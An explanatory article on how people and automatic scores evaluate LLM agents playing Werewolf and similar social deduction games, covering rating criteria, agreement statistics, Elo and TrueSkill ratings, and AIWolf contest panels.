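# Human evaluation of AI agents' strategic communication in social deduction games: methods and limits

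## Social deduction games and what is being judged

In a social deduction game, some players hold secret roles and the group tries to identify them through talk and votes. The most studied is Werewolf, also known as Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff created in 1986 as a psychology student at Moscow State University. An informed minority, the wolves, hides among an uninformed majority, the villagers. At night the wolves secretly kill a player. By day the survivors argue about who the wolves are and vote somebody out, so the wolves have to lie convincingly and the villagers have to detect their lies.

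Since 2014, computer scientists have run contests for programs, called agents, that play Werewolf. Since 2023, most agents have used large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and answer a written prompt with more text. These agents can keep a conversation going, but researchers have mostly had to ask people whether the conversation is good by players' standards.

Three related games appear in the same research. In Avalon, players propose and approve teams for a series of missions, which a hidden evil side tries to sabotage. In Secret Hitler, a liberal majority and a secret fascist minority elect governments and pass policies. One Night Werewolf shortens the game to one night, one discussion and one vote.

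### A round of Werewolf

The smallest common version has five players: a seer, a werewolf, a "possessed" and two villagers. *Beyond What to Say* (Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules that the AIWolf contests use. Each night the seer picks one player and learns whether that player is human or a werewolf. The possessed is a human who wants the werewolf to win, and the seer sees them as human. Villagers have no special ability. The village side wins if it votes out the werewolf, and the wolf side wins once the humans no longer outnumber the wolf. With five players, the wolf has to survive two votes.

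Suppose Ana is the seer, Ben the werewolf, Cleo the possessed, and Dev and Eve the villagers. Nobody knows anyone else's role. On the first night only the seer acts. Ana checks Ben and learns that he is a werewolf.

In the morning Ana speaks first: "I am the seer. I checked Ben, and he is a werewolf." This is a role claim, a public statement that one holds a certain role (AIWolf players call it "coming out"). Ana's claim is true, and making it is good strategy. Sato, Ozaki and Yokoyama (2024) point out in *An Implementation of Werewolf Agent That does not Truly Trust LLMs* that the wolf side has no chance if a lone seer names the wolf and nobody disputes the claim. Cleo cannot be certain that Ana is the seer, but if she is, Cleo has to save Ben. She therefore disputes the claim: "That is a lie. I am the seer. I checked Ben too, and he is human."

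Dev and Eve now have two claims that cannot both be true. If Ana is honest, Ben is the wolf and Cleo is the possessed. If Cleo is honest, Ana is the wolf or the possessed. Cleo avoided making a false accusation against Dev or Eve because the player she accused would have known she was lying. *Enhancing Dialogue Generation in Werewolf Game Through Situation Analysis and Persuasion Strategies* (Qi and Inaba, 2024) describes an easier case, in which one claimant calls a villager a werewolf and the other calls the same villager human. The villager knows their own role and can therefore tell which claimant is the real seer. Dev and Eve cannot check the claims this way because they don't know Ben's role.

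Then Ben answers the charge, badly: "Ana say seer, Cleo say seer. Ana talk first, too quick. Wolf is quick. Vote Ana." Eve is not persuaded, but Dev, who had meant to vote for Ben, changes his mind. Ana and Eve vote for Ben, but Ben, Cleo and Dev vote for Ana, who is out. That night Ben kills Eve. Ben and Cleo now hold two of the three remaining votes, so Dev goes next and the wolf side wins.

### How a language model takes part

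Any of these five could be an LLM agent. A server enforces the rules and records the game. On an agent's turn, the program that calls the model writes a prompt containing the rules, the agent's role, who is still alive, what everyone has said and how they voted, and anything only that agent knows, such as a seer's result. The program then posts the model's reply as a speech or extracts a vote from it. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, store both the raw text and the action their software extracted from it, to tell bad reasoning from a badly formatted answer.

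An agent playing as Ben would read that it is the werewolf, read Ana's and Cleo's claims, and have to produce the next speech. *AIWolfDial 2025* (Kano, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) describes contest rules that allow each agent four talks a day, normally of at most 125 characters excluding spaces, with a minute to produce each one.

Most designers add other components around the model. In *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024), each agent keeps a memory of game events and writes itself a summary after every debate. It also bids for the next turn to speak, from 0 (content to listen) to 4 (someone has addressed it and it must reply). The software shuffles the list of names before each vote because earlier work had found that models tend to pick the first or last name on a list. Tanaka and colleagues have their agent draft several private thoughts and score each from 1 to 5 for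 how much it is worth saying at that moment. If nobody is due to speak, the agent voices a considered thought only if it scores at least 4. Sato and colleagues let hand-written rules overrule the model. When a seer exposes their agent as a werewolf, the agent discards the model's reply and posts a prepared sentence claiming to be the real seer.

A person who scores an agent's speech is scoring the whole system that produced it, and in some cases a human programmer wrote the sentence being scored.

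### Four questions for a rater

A server can automatically report who won, but a win is weak evidence of how well a player communicated. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Survival* that a player can make poor decisions and still win because of strong teammates, and that a wolf can survive by echoing the village side and contributing almost nothing. Kano and colleagues add that the point of Werewolf is to play an interesting game, not simply to win it. Researchers therefore use raters, people who score, rank or label speeches or whole games. Song and colleagues object that such judgements are subjective. They are, and a vague question makes them more so, because "was this a good speech?" can mean at least four things.

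Human evaluators can judge naturalness, or whether the talk sounds like a person's, but studies define the word differently. Sato and colleagues' "naturalness" score was about grammar. Tanaka and colleagues asked whether the dialogue "felt natural and resembled a conversation between humans", and their prompt lets the model add a small typo or a minor slip, on the theory that flawless text looks less human. An agent could do well on one of these measures and poorly on the other.

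Strategic quality is how well a speech or vote serves the player's side, given what the player knew at the time. Raters who have seen the ending can easily overlook what the player knew, because they tend to judge the winner's choices as wise. Zhang and colleagues told their raters to check whether beliefs were based on the evidence available at the time, and not to give high marks merely because a side had won.

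Persuasive effect is how the speech influenced its listeners. Dev changed his vote after Ben spoke, but Eve kept hers. A rater who reads the game log, the written record of a game, can say whether the speech would have persuaded her, but that is a prediction about one reader, and the same words might fail with a different group.

Deception is an attempt to make others believe something false, and a player's role does not show whether they attempted it. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the speech of wolves and villagers in 150 games played by language models. They warn that a wolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken. Ben's first sentence, that Ana and Cleo both claim to be the seer, is true. If Dev had announced that Ana was the wolf, he would have said something false without meaning to deceive anyone.

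Ben's speech shows how much the four can differ. Its grammar is poor, and its argument is weak because a real seer has every reason to speak early. But it keeps open the possibility that Ana is lying, which is the one thing Ben's side needs, and it won Dev's vote. Suppose Ben had instead said: "I understand why everyone is worried, and in your place I would be too. Ana is our seer and she has done her best, but this time she is mistaken. I am not a werewolf. Please trust me."

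This version is courteous, fluent and responsive to what came before, but it loses the game. The seer's checks are never wrong under these rules, so when Ben concedes that Ana is the seer, he also concedes that he is the wolf and removes the doubt that Cleo's lie had created. Dev and Eve can then vote with Ana and win immediately. A rater would be right to prefer this version if asked about naturalness and to call it a disaster if asked about strategy. If asked about deception, the rater would need to know whether to judge the attempt or its success, because "I am not a werewolf" is a plain lie that fools no one.

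Real agents have made nearly the same mistake. Sato and colleagues gave an unmodified model the part of a wolf whom the seer had just named. It replied that it was certainly not a werewolf, that "the seer" was wrong, and that the others should believe it. Ten volunteers then scored replies from this model and from the agent with prepared sentences, without knowing which was which. For deceiving, the prepared sentences scored 4.00 out of 5 and the plain model 1.95. For naturalness, meaning grammar, the modified agent scored 3.60 and the plain model 4.28. The two scores come from different test situations, only two of them for deceiving, and the modified agent also had colourful personas that hurt its grammar, including one that speaks like a small child. The experiment therefore does not show that lying better makes an agent less fluent, but it does show that a single score for "quality" would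 have hidden a large difference in each direction.

### Scores, ranks and agreement

Raters mostly either score each item on a scale or rank the items in order. Scales commonly run from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7, with a description attached to at least the end points. Rankings spare the rater from deciding what a "4" means, but they only show how the items compare with each other, so the top-ranked agent may still be a dull speaker.

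Rating scales and direct comparisons can also give different results. Tanaka and colleagues asked ten people to watch replays of games from two versions of their agent. The new version had the higher average on all six 7-point scales, although none of the differences was statistically significant. When asked which version felt more natural and human-like overall, four of the same people picked the old one, three picked the new one, and three called it a tie.

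In a blind rating, raters do not know which agent or training condition produced the material. What else to hide from them depends on what they are judging. Cui and colleagues also hid the speaker's role, because a rater who knows that a speech came from a wolf may read guilt into it. Zhang and colleagues hid only which version of the model was playing, and showed raters every role and the agents' private notes. Raters need to know that a statement was a bluff to judge whether it was well chosen.

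Rater agreement is how far different people give the same item the same score. The usual summary is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between raters on the same items, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same scores were assigned to the items at random. If raters disagree a fifth as much as they would by chance, alpha is 0.8. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and a negative value means that raters disagree more than they would by chance. A common rule of thumb is to accept 0.8 and distrust anything under about 0.67. In Cui and colleagues' study, three raters who knew Werewolf scored 392 speeches on six qualities, such as overcompensation (defending oneself at disproportionate length), and alpha ranged from 0.867 to 0.958. Values this high mean that the three raters applied the scoring guide in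 the same way, but alpha would be just as high if the guide measured the wrong thing. Tanaka and colleagues had only one rater for each game, so they could not calculate agreement.

A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate is because it comes from a sample. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. In Cui and colleagues' data, wolves scored 0.417 points higher than villagers for overcompensation on a scale from 0 to 3, with an interval from 0.274 to 0.560. Chance is a poor explanation for this difference because the whole interval is above zero. For confident claims on thin evidence, the difference was -0.048, with an interval from -0.125 to 0.030. Because this interval includes zero, the data are consistent with no difference between wolves and villagers, but they do not prove that there is none.

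The bootstrap is a common way to get such an interval. A computer draws new samples from the data thousands of times, with repeats allowed, recalculates the result for each sample, and keeps the middle 95% of the results. For Werewolf, it should redraw whole games, because players respond to one another within a game and treating their speeches as independent would make the interval too narrow.

Spearman's rank correlation, written rho, measures how closely two orderings of the same items match. For n items without ties,

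$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose a panel ranks four agents by the quality of their talk, and the server ranks them by win rate, the share of games that their side won:

| Agent | Panel rank | Win-rate rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 3 | -2 | 4 |
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

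The squared differences add up to 6, and n(n² - 1) is 4 × 15 = 60, so rho is 1 - 36/60 = 0.4. Rho is 1 for identical orders, -1 for exactly reversed orders, and near 0 for unrelated ones. With so few items, rho is sensitive to small changes in ranking. If X and Y traded places in the win-rate column, it would fall to 0.2.

Rho is more informative with hundreds of items. Cui and colleagues also scored the same 392 speeches for emotion by counting words from a dictionary, and the rho between these counts and the human ratings of emotional overload was 0.157. Nearly all of the difference in counts between wolves and villagers came from one Chinese word, *tai*, meaning "too", which also appears in unemotional remarks such as "too much of a coincidence".

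## Win rates and other automatic scores

The server that runs a game of Werewolf stores every role, vote and death, so a short script can score the players without a human rater. This is cheap, and anyone with the logs can reproduce the scores. Bailis and colleagues said they built Werewolf Arena in 2024 partly because games between models need no human annotation and the test stays relevant as the models improve.

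Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, make a stronger claim for the public leaderboards that Google DeepMind and Kaggle run. They argue that human and LLM judges apply inconsistent standards and tend to favour long answers, whereas a win is a matter of fact. Their Werewolf leaderboard uses 31,472 games. A rater who spent ten minutes on each game's log would need more than 5,000 hours.

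### Win rate by side and role

An overall win rate combines results from sides whose chances of winning may be very different. In a simulation by Bailis and colleagues, a village whose members exchanged no information won 1.2% of 100,000 games. When the seer announced every wolf they found and everyone believed them, the village always won.

Small rule changes also change win rates. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight seats for 500 games under each of several rule sets. Under the standard rules the village won 73.4% of games, because the seer could reveal their role immediately and the doctor could then protect the seer every night. The designers then stopped the doctor from protecting themselves or the same player twice running, let tied votes eliminate nobody, and rotated the order of speaking and voting, and the village's win rate fell to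 56.7%. The wolves' win rate therefore rose from about 27% to 43%, although the model playing them was no more skilful.

For this reason, many leaderboards report the sides separately. Clocktower Radio ranks models at Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf, and has each pair play mirrored games. Its top two models have almost the same rating, 1747 and 1743, but Kimi K2.6 won 76% of its games on the good side and 74% on the evil side, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro won 88% and 58%. This difference matters to anyone studying deception, and it is not visible in the overall ratings.

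### Elo, TrueSkill and equilibrium ratings

A raw win rate also ignores how strong the opponents were. Elo ratings, which come from chess, correct for this. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A's expected score, $E_A$, is 50% against an opponent with the same rating and 76% against one rated 200 points lower. After the game, A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ scales the change. With $K = 32$, beating an opponent with the same rating earns 16 points, and beating one rated 200 points lower earns about 8. A Bradley-Terry model, which Clocktower Radio uses, has the same kind of curve but fits all the ratings at once, so the order of the games doesn't matter.

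Werewolf has more than two players, so an Elo rating requires a rule for when one model has beaten another. Foaster runs a six-player benchmark in which one model plays both wolves and another plays the whole village. Each model gets one Elo rating as wolf and another as villager, meant to separate manipulation from resistance to it. GPT-5 had a wolf rating of 1508, followed by Grok 4 Fast at 1242 and six other models between 1103 and 1172. In Game Arena, different models play in the same game, and one model beats another whenever its side wins and the other's side loses.

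TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers developed for online games, handles teams directly. It describes each player's skill as a bell curve with a mean μ and an uncertainty σ. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) used it for a NeurIPS 2025 contest that drew 944 agents from 76 teams. Everyone starts at μ = 25 and σ = 8.3. A surprising result changes the means much more than an expected one, and σ shrinks as evidence builds up. Under the usual settings, with no draws, when one newcomer beats another, the winner's mean rises to about 29.2 and the loser's drops to about 20.8. In a team game, the system compares the teams' combined skill and then raises the mean of every member of the winning team, even those who said nothing useful.

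All these ratings depend on which games are in the data. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, showed that Elo-based systems can absorb biases in the data and even reinforce them. In Werewolf, for example, a model might climb by doing well in a common but easy role. Game Arena's main Werewolf score tries to prevent this by treating the evaluation itself as a game. Two imaginary players each choose a model, and a third chooses the role on which to compare them. If $v(A, r)$ is model A's win rate in role $r$, the payoffs are

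$$u_A = v(A,r) - v(B,r), \qquad u_B = -u_A, \qquad u_{role} = |u_A|$$

The third player therefore looks for roles that separate the models. The solution is an equilibrium, a set of probabilities over match-ups, and the method picks the one that spreads its weight most widely. A model's rating is its average result against the opponents and roles drawn from that equilibrium. The method also gives less weight to roles with noisy win rates. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report both kinds of rating, with 95% intervals, for eight models that were current in February 2026:

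| Model | Equilibrium rating | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% (-0.01 to 0.21) | 151 (144 to 160) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | -0.36% (-0.67 to -0.05) | 124 (116 to 132) |
| GPT-5.2 | -1.12% (-1.72 to -0.52) | 122 (115 to 130) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | -1.31% (-1.98 to -0.64) | 110 (103 to 119) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | -3.67% (-4.33 to -3.01) | 96 (89 to 105) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | -5.23% (-6.05 to -4.41) | 50 (43 to 59) |
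| Grok 4 | -5.28% (-6.17 to -4.39) | 39 (33 to 48) |
| GPT-5 mini | -6.78% (-7.93 to -5.63) | 0 (fixed) |

The order is the same either way, which is reassuring. The same two Gemini models led the leaderboard when Kelly (2026) announced it in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. Google makes both models, and the designers balanced the rules using games the eventual winner played against itself. An outside group could usefully repeat the comparison with rules balanced using another model.

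The Elo gaps in Werewolf are small. The best model leads the worst by 151 points, which means that when one wins and the other loses, the best model should win about 70% of the time. In chess on the same platform, the gap between top and bottom was 1,325 points. One likely reason for the difference is that a Werewolf player is only one of eight, while a chess player makes every move for their side.

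### How many games are enough

The usual 95% margin of error for a win rate $p$ over $n$ independent games is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An agent that wins 60% of 75 games has a margin of error of about 11 points, so its true win rate could plausibly be between 49% and 71%. An agent that wins 6 of 13 games has a win rate of 46% and a margin of about 27 points, though this margin is only approximate because the sample is so small. The resulting range, 19% to 73%, is too wide to be of much use. Halving the margin takes four times as many games. A researcher needs nearly 400 games from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true win rates of 60% and 50%.

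Early benchmarks used far fewer games than this. In Werewolf Arena, each pair of models played ten games, five on each side, and each model played five games against itself. Bailis and colleagues took self-play win rates of 40–60% as a sign that the rules were balanced, but over five games that range means the village won two or three times. They acknowledged that the number of games limited the statistical significance of their comparison between the two best models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.

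Foaster's original tournament had seven models and ten matches per pair, so each model played 60 matches. If half of those were as wolf, a win rate near 50% would have a margin of error of 18 percentage points, or about 130 Elo points. GPT-5's lead is larger than that, but the order of the six models rated between 1103 and 1172 could easily be chance. Clocktower Radio publishes similar margins of about 100 points either way for models with 26 to 34 matches.

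A thousand games can be too few to settle a ranking. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no loops (A beat B, B beat C and C beat A) in their full data, but they found an average of two in each sample of 1,000 games drawn from it.

### What a win leaves out

Playing more games reduces the effect of luck on a win rate, but teammates still share the same result. In the five-player game described earlier, Ana, who named the wolf, gets the same loss as Dev, who helped vote Ana out. Ben, who spoke clumsily, gets the same win as Cleo, who told a useful lie.

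With enough games and shuffled teams, a researcher can estimate how much one player contributes. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared how teams did with one model in a given seat and with another model in its place. Teams did better with Gemini 3 Pro in the seat, whatever the role and whichever model it replaced. This method improves on crediting everyone equally, but the estimate includes the effects of votes and night actions as well as speeches. For example, a wolf that guesses the seer's identity and kills them on the first night improves its side's chances without speaking publicly.

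An agent can win mainly because its opponents make mistakes. The *MINDGAMES* contest included a six-player version of Werewolf called Secret Mafia, and 50.3% of its 882 final-stage games contained at least one invalid action, such as an attempt to protect a dead player. The top agent in the division for small models made such errors in 4 of its 130 games, while an opponent made one in 129 of them. In 61 of those 129 games, the opponent's error was serious enough to count as a forfeit. Games that broke down did so after fewer than three turns on average, whereas a normal game lasts 8 to 12. Wang and colleagues conclude that a high rank mostly reflected an ability to survive other agents' failures. They suggest reading any leaderboard this way if more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical breakdown comes before the halfway point.

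The choice of score also affected which agents looked good in that contest. Agents in the small-model division had positive TrueSkill ratings even though their wins and losses nearly cancelled out. Agents in the unrestricted division had higher total rewards but lower TrueSkill ratings.

Mistakes in argument decide games too. Foaster describes Grok 4 Fast as a wolf that waits for the village to make a mistake and then encourages it, and judges that most models below the top rely on village mistakes or chaos to survive. The same behaviour can therefore win or lose depending on who the other players are. In one Foaster game, a seer played by GPT-OSS exposed a Grok 4 wolf, who claimed to be the real seer. The wolf's partner backed the claim at once, a villager believed them, and the village lost its seer. In another game, villagers played by Qwen3 noticed that two Grok 4 wolves kept defending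 each other and had both voted for the same candidate for mayor. The villagers eliminated one wolf, and the witch poisoned the other.

Bailis and colleagues saw something similar with style. GPT-4's wolves made long, indirect, collaborative speeches, and villagers played by Gemini 1.5 Pro treated the wordiness as suspicious. GPT-4's low score as a wolf in those games therefore partly reflects how Gemini responds to that style. People might react differently, and a wolf that fools other models may not fool them.

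Using the same opponents in every test solves part of this problem. Wang and colleagues released a frozen set of agents for future tests, including four for Secret Mafia, with a schedule of 96 games that balances seats and roles. The frozen agents' ratings never change, so scores from different years will be comparable, although they will only show how an agent does against those four.

### Survival and identification

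Other automatic scores rate each player individually. Survival scores record how many rounds a player lasts or whether they are alive at the end. Identification accuracy compares a player's suspicions or votes with the true roles. In the five-player game, identification accuracy does better than win rate because Ana and Eve, who voted for the wolf, score 1 out of 1, while Dev scores 0. Survival time wrongly ranks Dev above both of them, because Ana went out first and Eve went out before Dev.

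Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculated several such scores for their eight models and found little difference between the models. Survival of key roles was around 0.5 for most of them, identification precision around 0.65 for all, and voting success close to 1. They attribute this to capable models settling on a target during the discussion and then voting together, partly to avoid standing out, so a vote shows conformity more than private deduction. A player who has worked out the truth may also vote for someone else to stay hidden. A survival score penalizes sacrificing a seer, even when that is the best move.

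Werewolf Arena's scores for the seer come closer to measuring talk. Bailis and colleagues counted how often a seer's accusation of a real wolf led to that wolf's exile ("believed") and how often the village exiled the seer instead ("backfired"). GPT-4o's seers were believed 90.9% of the time, and none of their accusations backfired. Gemini Flash's seers were believed 0% of the time. That 0% probably describes a single accusation, because Flash's seers made only about one reveal every two games and 14.3% of their reveals named a wolf, which is consistent with one in seven. The count also relied on a language model's judgement to find the reveals in the logs.

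### Training on wins alone

Wins are an unclear signal of how well a model played, both for people reading a leaderboard and for models trained on them. Zhang and colleagues tested training on wins in six social deduction games. The model in training held one seat, models that did not learn held the rest, and the reward was 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost. Learning was unstable. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked near 0.88 and ended near 0.38. The peak of a noisy curve is always partly luck, but a lasting improvement would not have ended that low. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which is sparse because it gives one number for a whole game, and entangled because that number combines the model's reasoning and speeches with everyone else's responses.

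### Scoring beliefs and decisions

An alternative is to score what a player believed and did along the way. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, did this for 1,080 nine-player games of Werewolf. A separate program keeps, for each agent, a running estimate of every other player's role, using only what that agent is allowed to know. In the main version, each event changes the estimate $b$ that a player has a certain role by

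$$\text{logit}(b_{new}) = \text{logit}(b_{old}) + w \cdot d \cdot c$$

where logit is the logarithm of the odds, $w$ is the weight of that kind of event, $d$ is the direction in which it points, and $c$ is the credibility of its source. Suppose Dev thinks there is a 30% chance that Ben is a wolf, and Ana then accuses Ben. With $w = 2$, $d = 1$ and a credibility of 0.75, the estimate rises to 66%. If Dev hardly trusts Ana and her credibility is 0.25, it rises only to 41%.

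After the game, the researchers compare these estimates with the true roles. They can check how often the top suspect was a wolf, whether the agent acted on its estimate, and whether it made an obvious blunder, such as a witch poisoning someone on her own side. An agent that ignores a strong estimate may have made a mistake or had a better reason, or it may be a wolf hiding its role.

The largest comparison used 200 pairs of games with matching random seeds. The village side won 39.0% of games when agents' prompts included the estimates and 20.5% when they did not, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Witches also made fewer poisoning errors with the estimates. Judging by win rate alone, agents seem to play better when they have better beliefs.

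The other measurements don't fit that explanation. Agents' actions matched the estimates only about 21% of the time, and giving the estimates only to the wolves helped the village more than giving them only to the village. Gao and colleagues therefore report an association without claiming a cause. They also point out that the prompt without estimates was the same belief-oriented prompt with its contents removed, so some of the gap could come from a poor baseline. They found prompts that pushed agents to follow the estimates unreliable and rejected that change.

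People chose the audit's weights by hand, and its estimates may not be well calibrated, so an agent that departs from them may be more accurate. The program also updates from structured events such as claims, votes and deaths, and does not score how well a player argued. If Ana says "I checked Ben, and he is a werewolf" and another seer makes the same claim in a rambling, unconvincing speech, the program can record the same event for both.

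## Panels that rank agents from game logs

In the natural-language division of the AIWolf contests, the organisers collect logs of agents playing one another, and a small panel of people reads the logs and judges the agents' talk against a short list of criteria. Since 2024 the organisers have published win rates beside these judgements, so anyone can check whether highly rated agents also win.

### How the criteria developed

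AIWolf has a protocol division, in which agents exchange messages in a simplified artificial language, and a natural-language division, in which they have to use ordinary Japanese or English. *Natural Language Task in AI Werewolf Contest* (Kano and Inaba, 2018) reports on the first natural-language contest, which was in Japanese, and gives both game statistics and people's ratings.

*Overview of AIWolfDial 2019 Shared Task* (Kano, Aranha and colleagues, 2019) lists five criteria that raters scored on five-level scales: how natural an agent's expressions were, how well its talk fitted the context, whether it contradicted itself, whether its votes and night actions matched what it had said, and how varied and in character its language was. Most of the five agents that year searched for keywords and replied with prepared sentences. One agent, Dreaming, could fall back on "Well, I will just keep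 dreaming." The best Japanese agent, Udon, averaged 4.00 out of 5, but 3.06 when Google's translation service put its speeches into English.

The 2020 contest kept the same criteria. The organisers warned entrants on its web page, AIWolfDial's *shared task*, that vague remarks that fit any context are not always natural in Werewolf. This warning became more important once agents used large language models, which readily produce fluent remarks that commit the speaker to nothing.

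By 2023 most agents used ChatGPT. Kano, Watanabe and colleagues (2023) still left out win rates in *AIWolfDial 2023*, partly because they could not run enough games and partly because an agent can win without meaningful conversation. For example, in one game they annotated, only the wolf, an agent called am, and two villagers were left on the second day. Am announced, "Wow, I'm a werewolf." Confessing at this stage can help a wolf if the possessed is still alive, because the two can outvote the last villager, but in this game the possessed was already out. One villager, kanolab, sensibly called for a vote against am. The other, ChatWolf, had said it would trust am, and it voted kanolab out, so the wolf side won.

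Am had the highest average score that year, 3.80, for matching its actions to its talk. In the annotated game, it said it would vote for kanolab and did so, but its confession should have lost it the game. The criterion therefore measures consistency, which is only part of strategic quality.

The score for matching actions to talk may not measure that match very well. The agent with the best overall average, sUper IL, chose its votes, attacks and seer's checks at random, yet it scored 3.55 on this measure, the second highest of six agents. Perhaps its random votes happened to look sensible in the games that the raters read. A likelier explanation is a halo effect, in which raters who are impressed by one quality give higher scores for others. sUper IL also had the highest scores for natural expression, context and consistency.

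The criteria influenced the agents' design as well as their scores. ChatWolf's designers said they put fluent talk ahead of winning because none of the criteria mentioned wins. Their agent had the lowest overall average of the six, 2.98, but shared the top score for varied expression, 4.15. In the annotated game, it said, "If we had 100 votes every day, who would win". The criterion for varied expression may have rewarded odd remarks like this.

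The following year, Kano, Sahashi and colleagues (2024) reported win rates alongside the ratings in *AIWolfDial 2024*. The best-rated Japanese agent, a new version of kanolab, averaged 3.87 and won 47.5% of its 40 games. The two agents with the most wins, sUper IL and satozaki, tied for the top score for acting consistently with what they said. The organisers considered this connection between winning and consistency reasonable.

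The panels were small. The organisers say that four of them scored the 2024 Japanese agents, but every published average is a multiple of one third, which suggests three raters. With three raters, a one-point change in one person's score moves an agent's average on that criterion by 0.33.

### The 2025 contest

Eight teams entered the five-player track in 2025, and six of them also entered a new 13-player track. Some teams ran two or three copies of their agent to fill the 13 seats. The larger game has three wolves, who can "whisper" to one another at night. It also adds a medium, who learns whether the player voted out was a wolf, and a bodyguard, who can protect one player each night. Seven of the eight agents used language models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The eighth, mille, used hand-written rules from a 2017 protocol agent and translated that agent's messages into English.

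Kano and colleagues turned the old criteria into questions, added one about teamwork, and replaced scores with ranks. Four raters each read ten logs per track and put the agents in each game in order on these points:

- A: whether the utterances are natural
- B: whether the conversation is natural and takes account of context
- C: whether the agent avoids contradicting itself
- D: whether its votes and night actions match what it says
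- E: whether it is expressive and plays its assigned character distinctively
- F: "Is there evidence of team play?" (13 players only)

Ranking 13 agents on six criteria means assigning 78 places for each log, or 780 for a rater who ranks ten logs. A rater might be sure which few agents were best and worst but much less sure which was seventh.

The server gives every agent a character to play, so criterion E partly measures acting. One example in AIWolfDial's rules is Minato, a gentle ten-year-old boy who has trouble asserting himself. If an agent playing Minato is the seer and has found the wolf, staying timid would fit the character, while a firm accusation would help the village. A good writer could do both, but criterion E rewards only staying in character.

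None of the six criteria measures whether a speech changed anyone's mind or whether a lie fooled anyone. Good deception may even lower an agent's scores on criteria C and D. A wolf who promises to vote for one player and then votes for another has not matched actions to words, although the broken promise may win the game. Villagers also lie: Okada and Ito (2025), in *Towards a Strategic Werewolf AI Based on Expert Strategies in Five-Player Werewolf*, describe villagers falsely claiming to be the seer as a sophisticated tactic, and they built it into their agent, GPTaku. A villager who makes this claim and later withdraws it has contradicted herself on purpose. The raters placed GPTaku third of eight for naturalness and sixth for consistency, as one would expect if they penalised the tactic, but the average scores do not show their reasons.

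Entrants can count from the logs how often the player their agent accuses is voted out. In *Influence of Utterance Impressions on Decision-Making in LLM-to-LLM Discussions*, Watanabe and Kano (2025) report on their agent, kanolab-nw, which they designed to end the day by casting suspicion on a chosen target. As the possessed in five-player games, it tried this 15 times on the first day, and the village voted the target out 11 times. As a wolf in 13-player games, it tried 27 times, and the target was voted out twice, once without any votes from the village side. These counts do not prove persuasion, because the other players may already have suspected the target. But they differ sharply between the two tracks, and they concern a skill that matters in Werewolf and that the panel had no criterion for.

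Another doubt is whether the raters were independent of the entrants. Kano and colleagues thank members of the Kano Laboratory at Shizuoka University for helping to evaluate the logs, and two of the eight agents, kanolab-nw and yharada, came from that laboratory. In the introduction to the workshop's proceedings, Kano (2025) thanks the local organising team for the subjective evaluations. In 2023 and 2024 the organisers stated that the people who scored the Japanese agents had no part in any entry. They made no such statement in 2025, and they do not mention hiding the agents' names.

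The results show no clear sign of favouritism. Yharada came first for naturalness, but kanolab-nw tied for fifth. The organisers also tried GPT-5 as a judge, and it too ranked yharada first. Still, raters may recognise a colleague's agent and know what it is trying to do. Blind rating by people from outside the laboratory would have removed this doubt.

### What the raters and the logs showed

In the five-player track, sunamelli had the best average rank for context, consistency and matching actions to talk. CanisLupus was best for character, and mille was last on every criterion. Yharada led for naturalness with an average rank of 2.125, just ahead of sunamelli at 2.167. The published decimals imply that each average comes from 24 rankings (four raters on six games), so the difference is one place in one ranking.

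In the 13-player games, the three copies of sunamelli took the top three places for naturalness, context and consistency. CamelliaDragons, a GPT-4o agent, came last on all six criteria, below even the rule-based mille. It had ranked near the middle in the five-player games, and Kano and colleagues do not explain the drop.

They also report no measure of rater agreement, and readers can't calculate Krippendorff's alpha from averages alone. The raters did agree about the worst agent. CamelliaDragons averaged 12.875 over 40 rankings, and since 13 is the lowest possible place, at least 35 of those rankings must have put it last. An average near 7 is harder to interpret, because it could mean that everyone placed the agent in the middle or that some placed it near the top and others near the bottom.

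The organisers also read the logs for recurring problems and found the 13-player talk less fluent and less sensitive to context than they had expected from recent language models. Agents often ignored remarks addressed to them by name, although the contest rules expect some response. They also failed to take up important information, including role claims, which can lose the village strong evidence if, for example, a seer names a wolf and nobody reacts. Some agents repeated themselves or remarked that it was quiet before the day's first speaking turn. Several would agree with the same statement one after another. The wolves coordinated less in their whispers than the organisers had hoped. The organisers saw fewer of these communication problems in five-player games.

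Kano and colleagues suggest that the agents' prompts needed more work and that 13 players create more relationships than a simple use of a language model can handle. The format may also have contributed to the agents' problems, because each agent has only four talks a day, could face as many as 48 from the others, and cannot respond to anything said in the same turn. A person under these limits would also leave some questions unanswered. The organisers give examples but no counts, so readers cannot tell from their analysis which agents were worst or whether the next year's agents are better.

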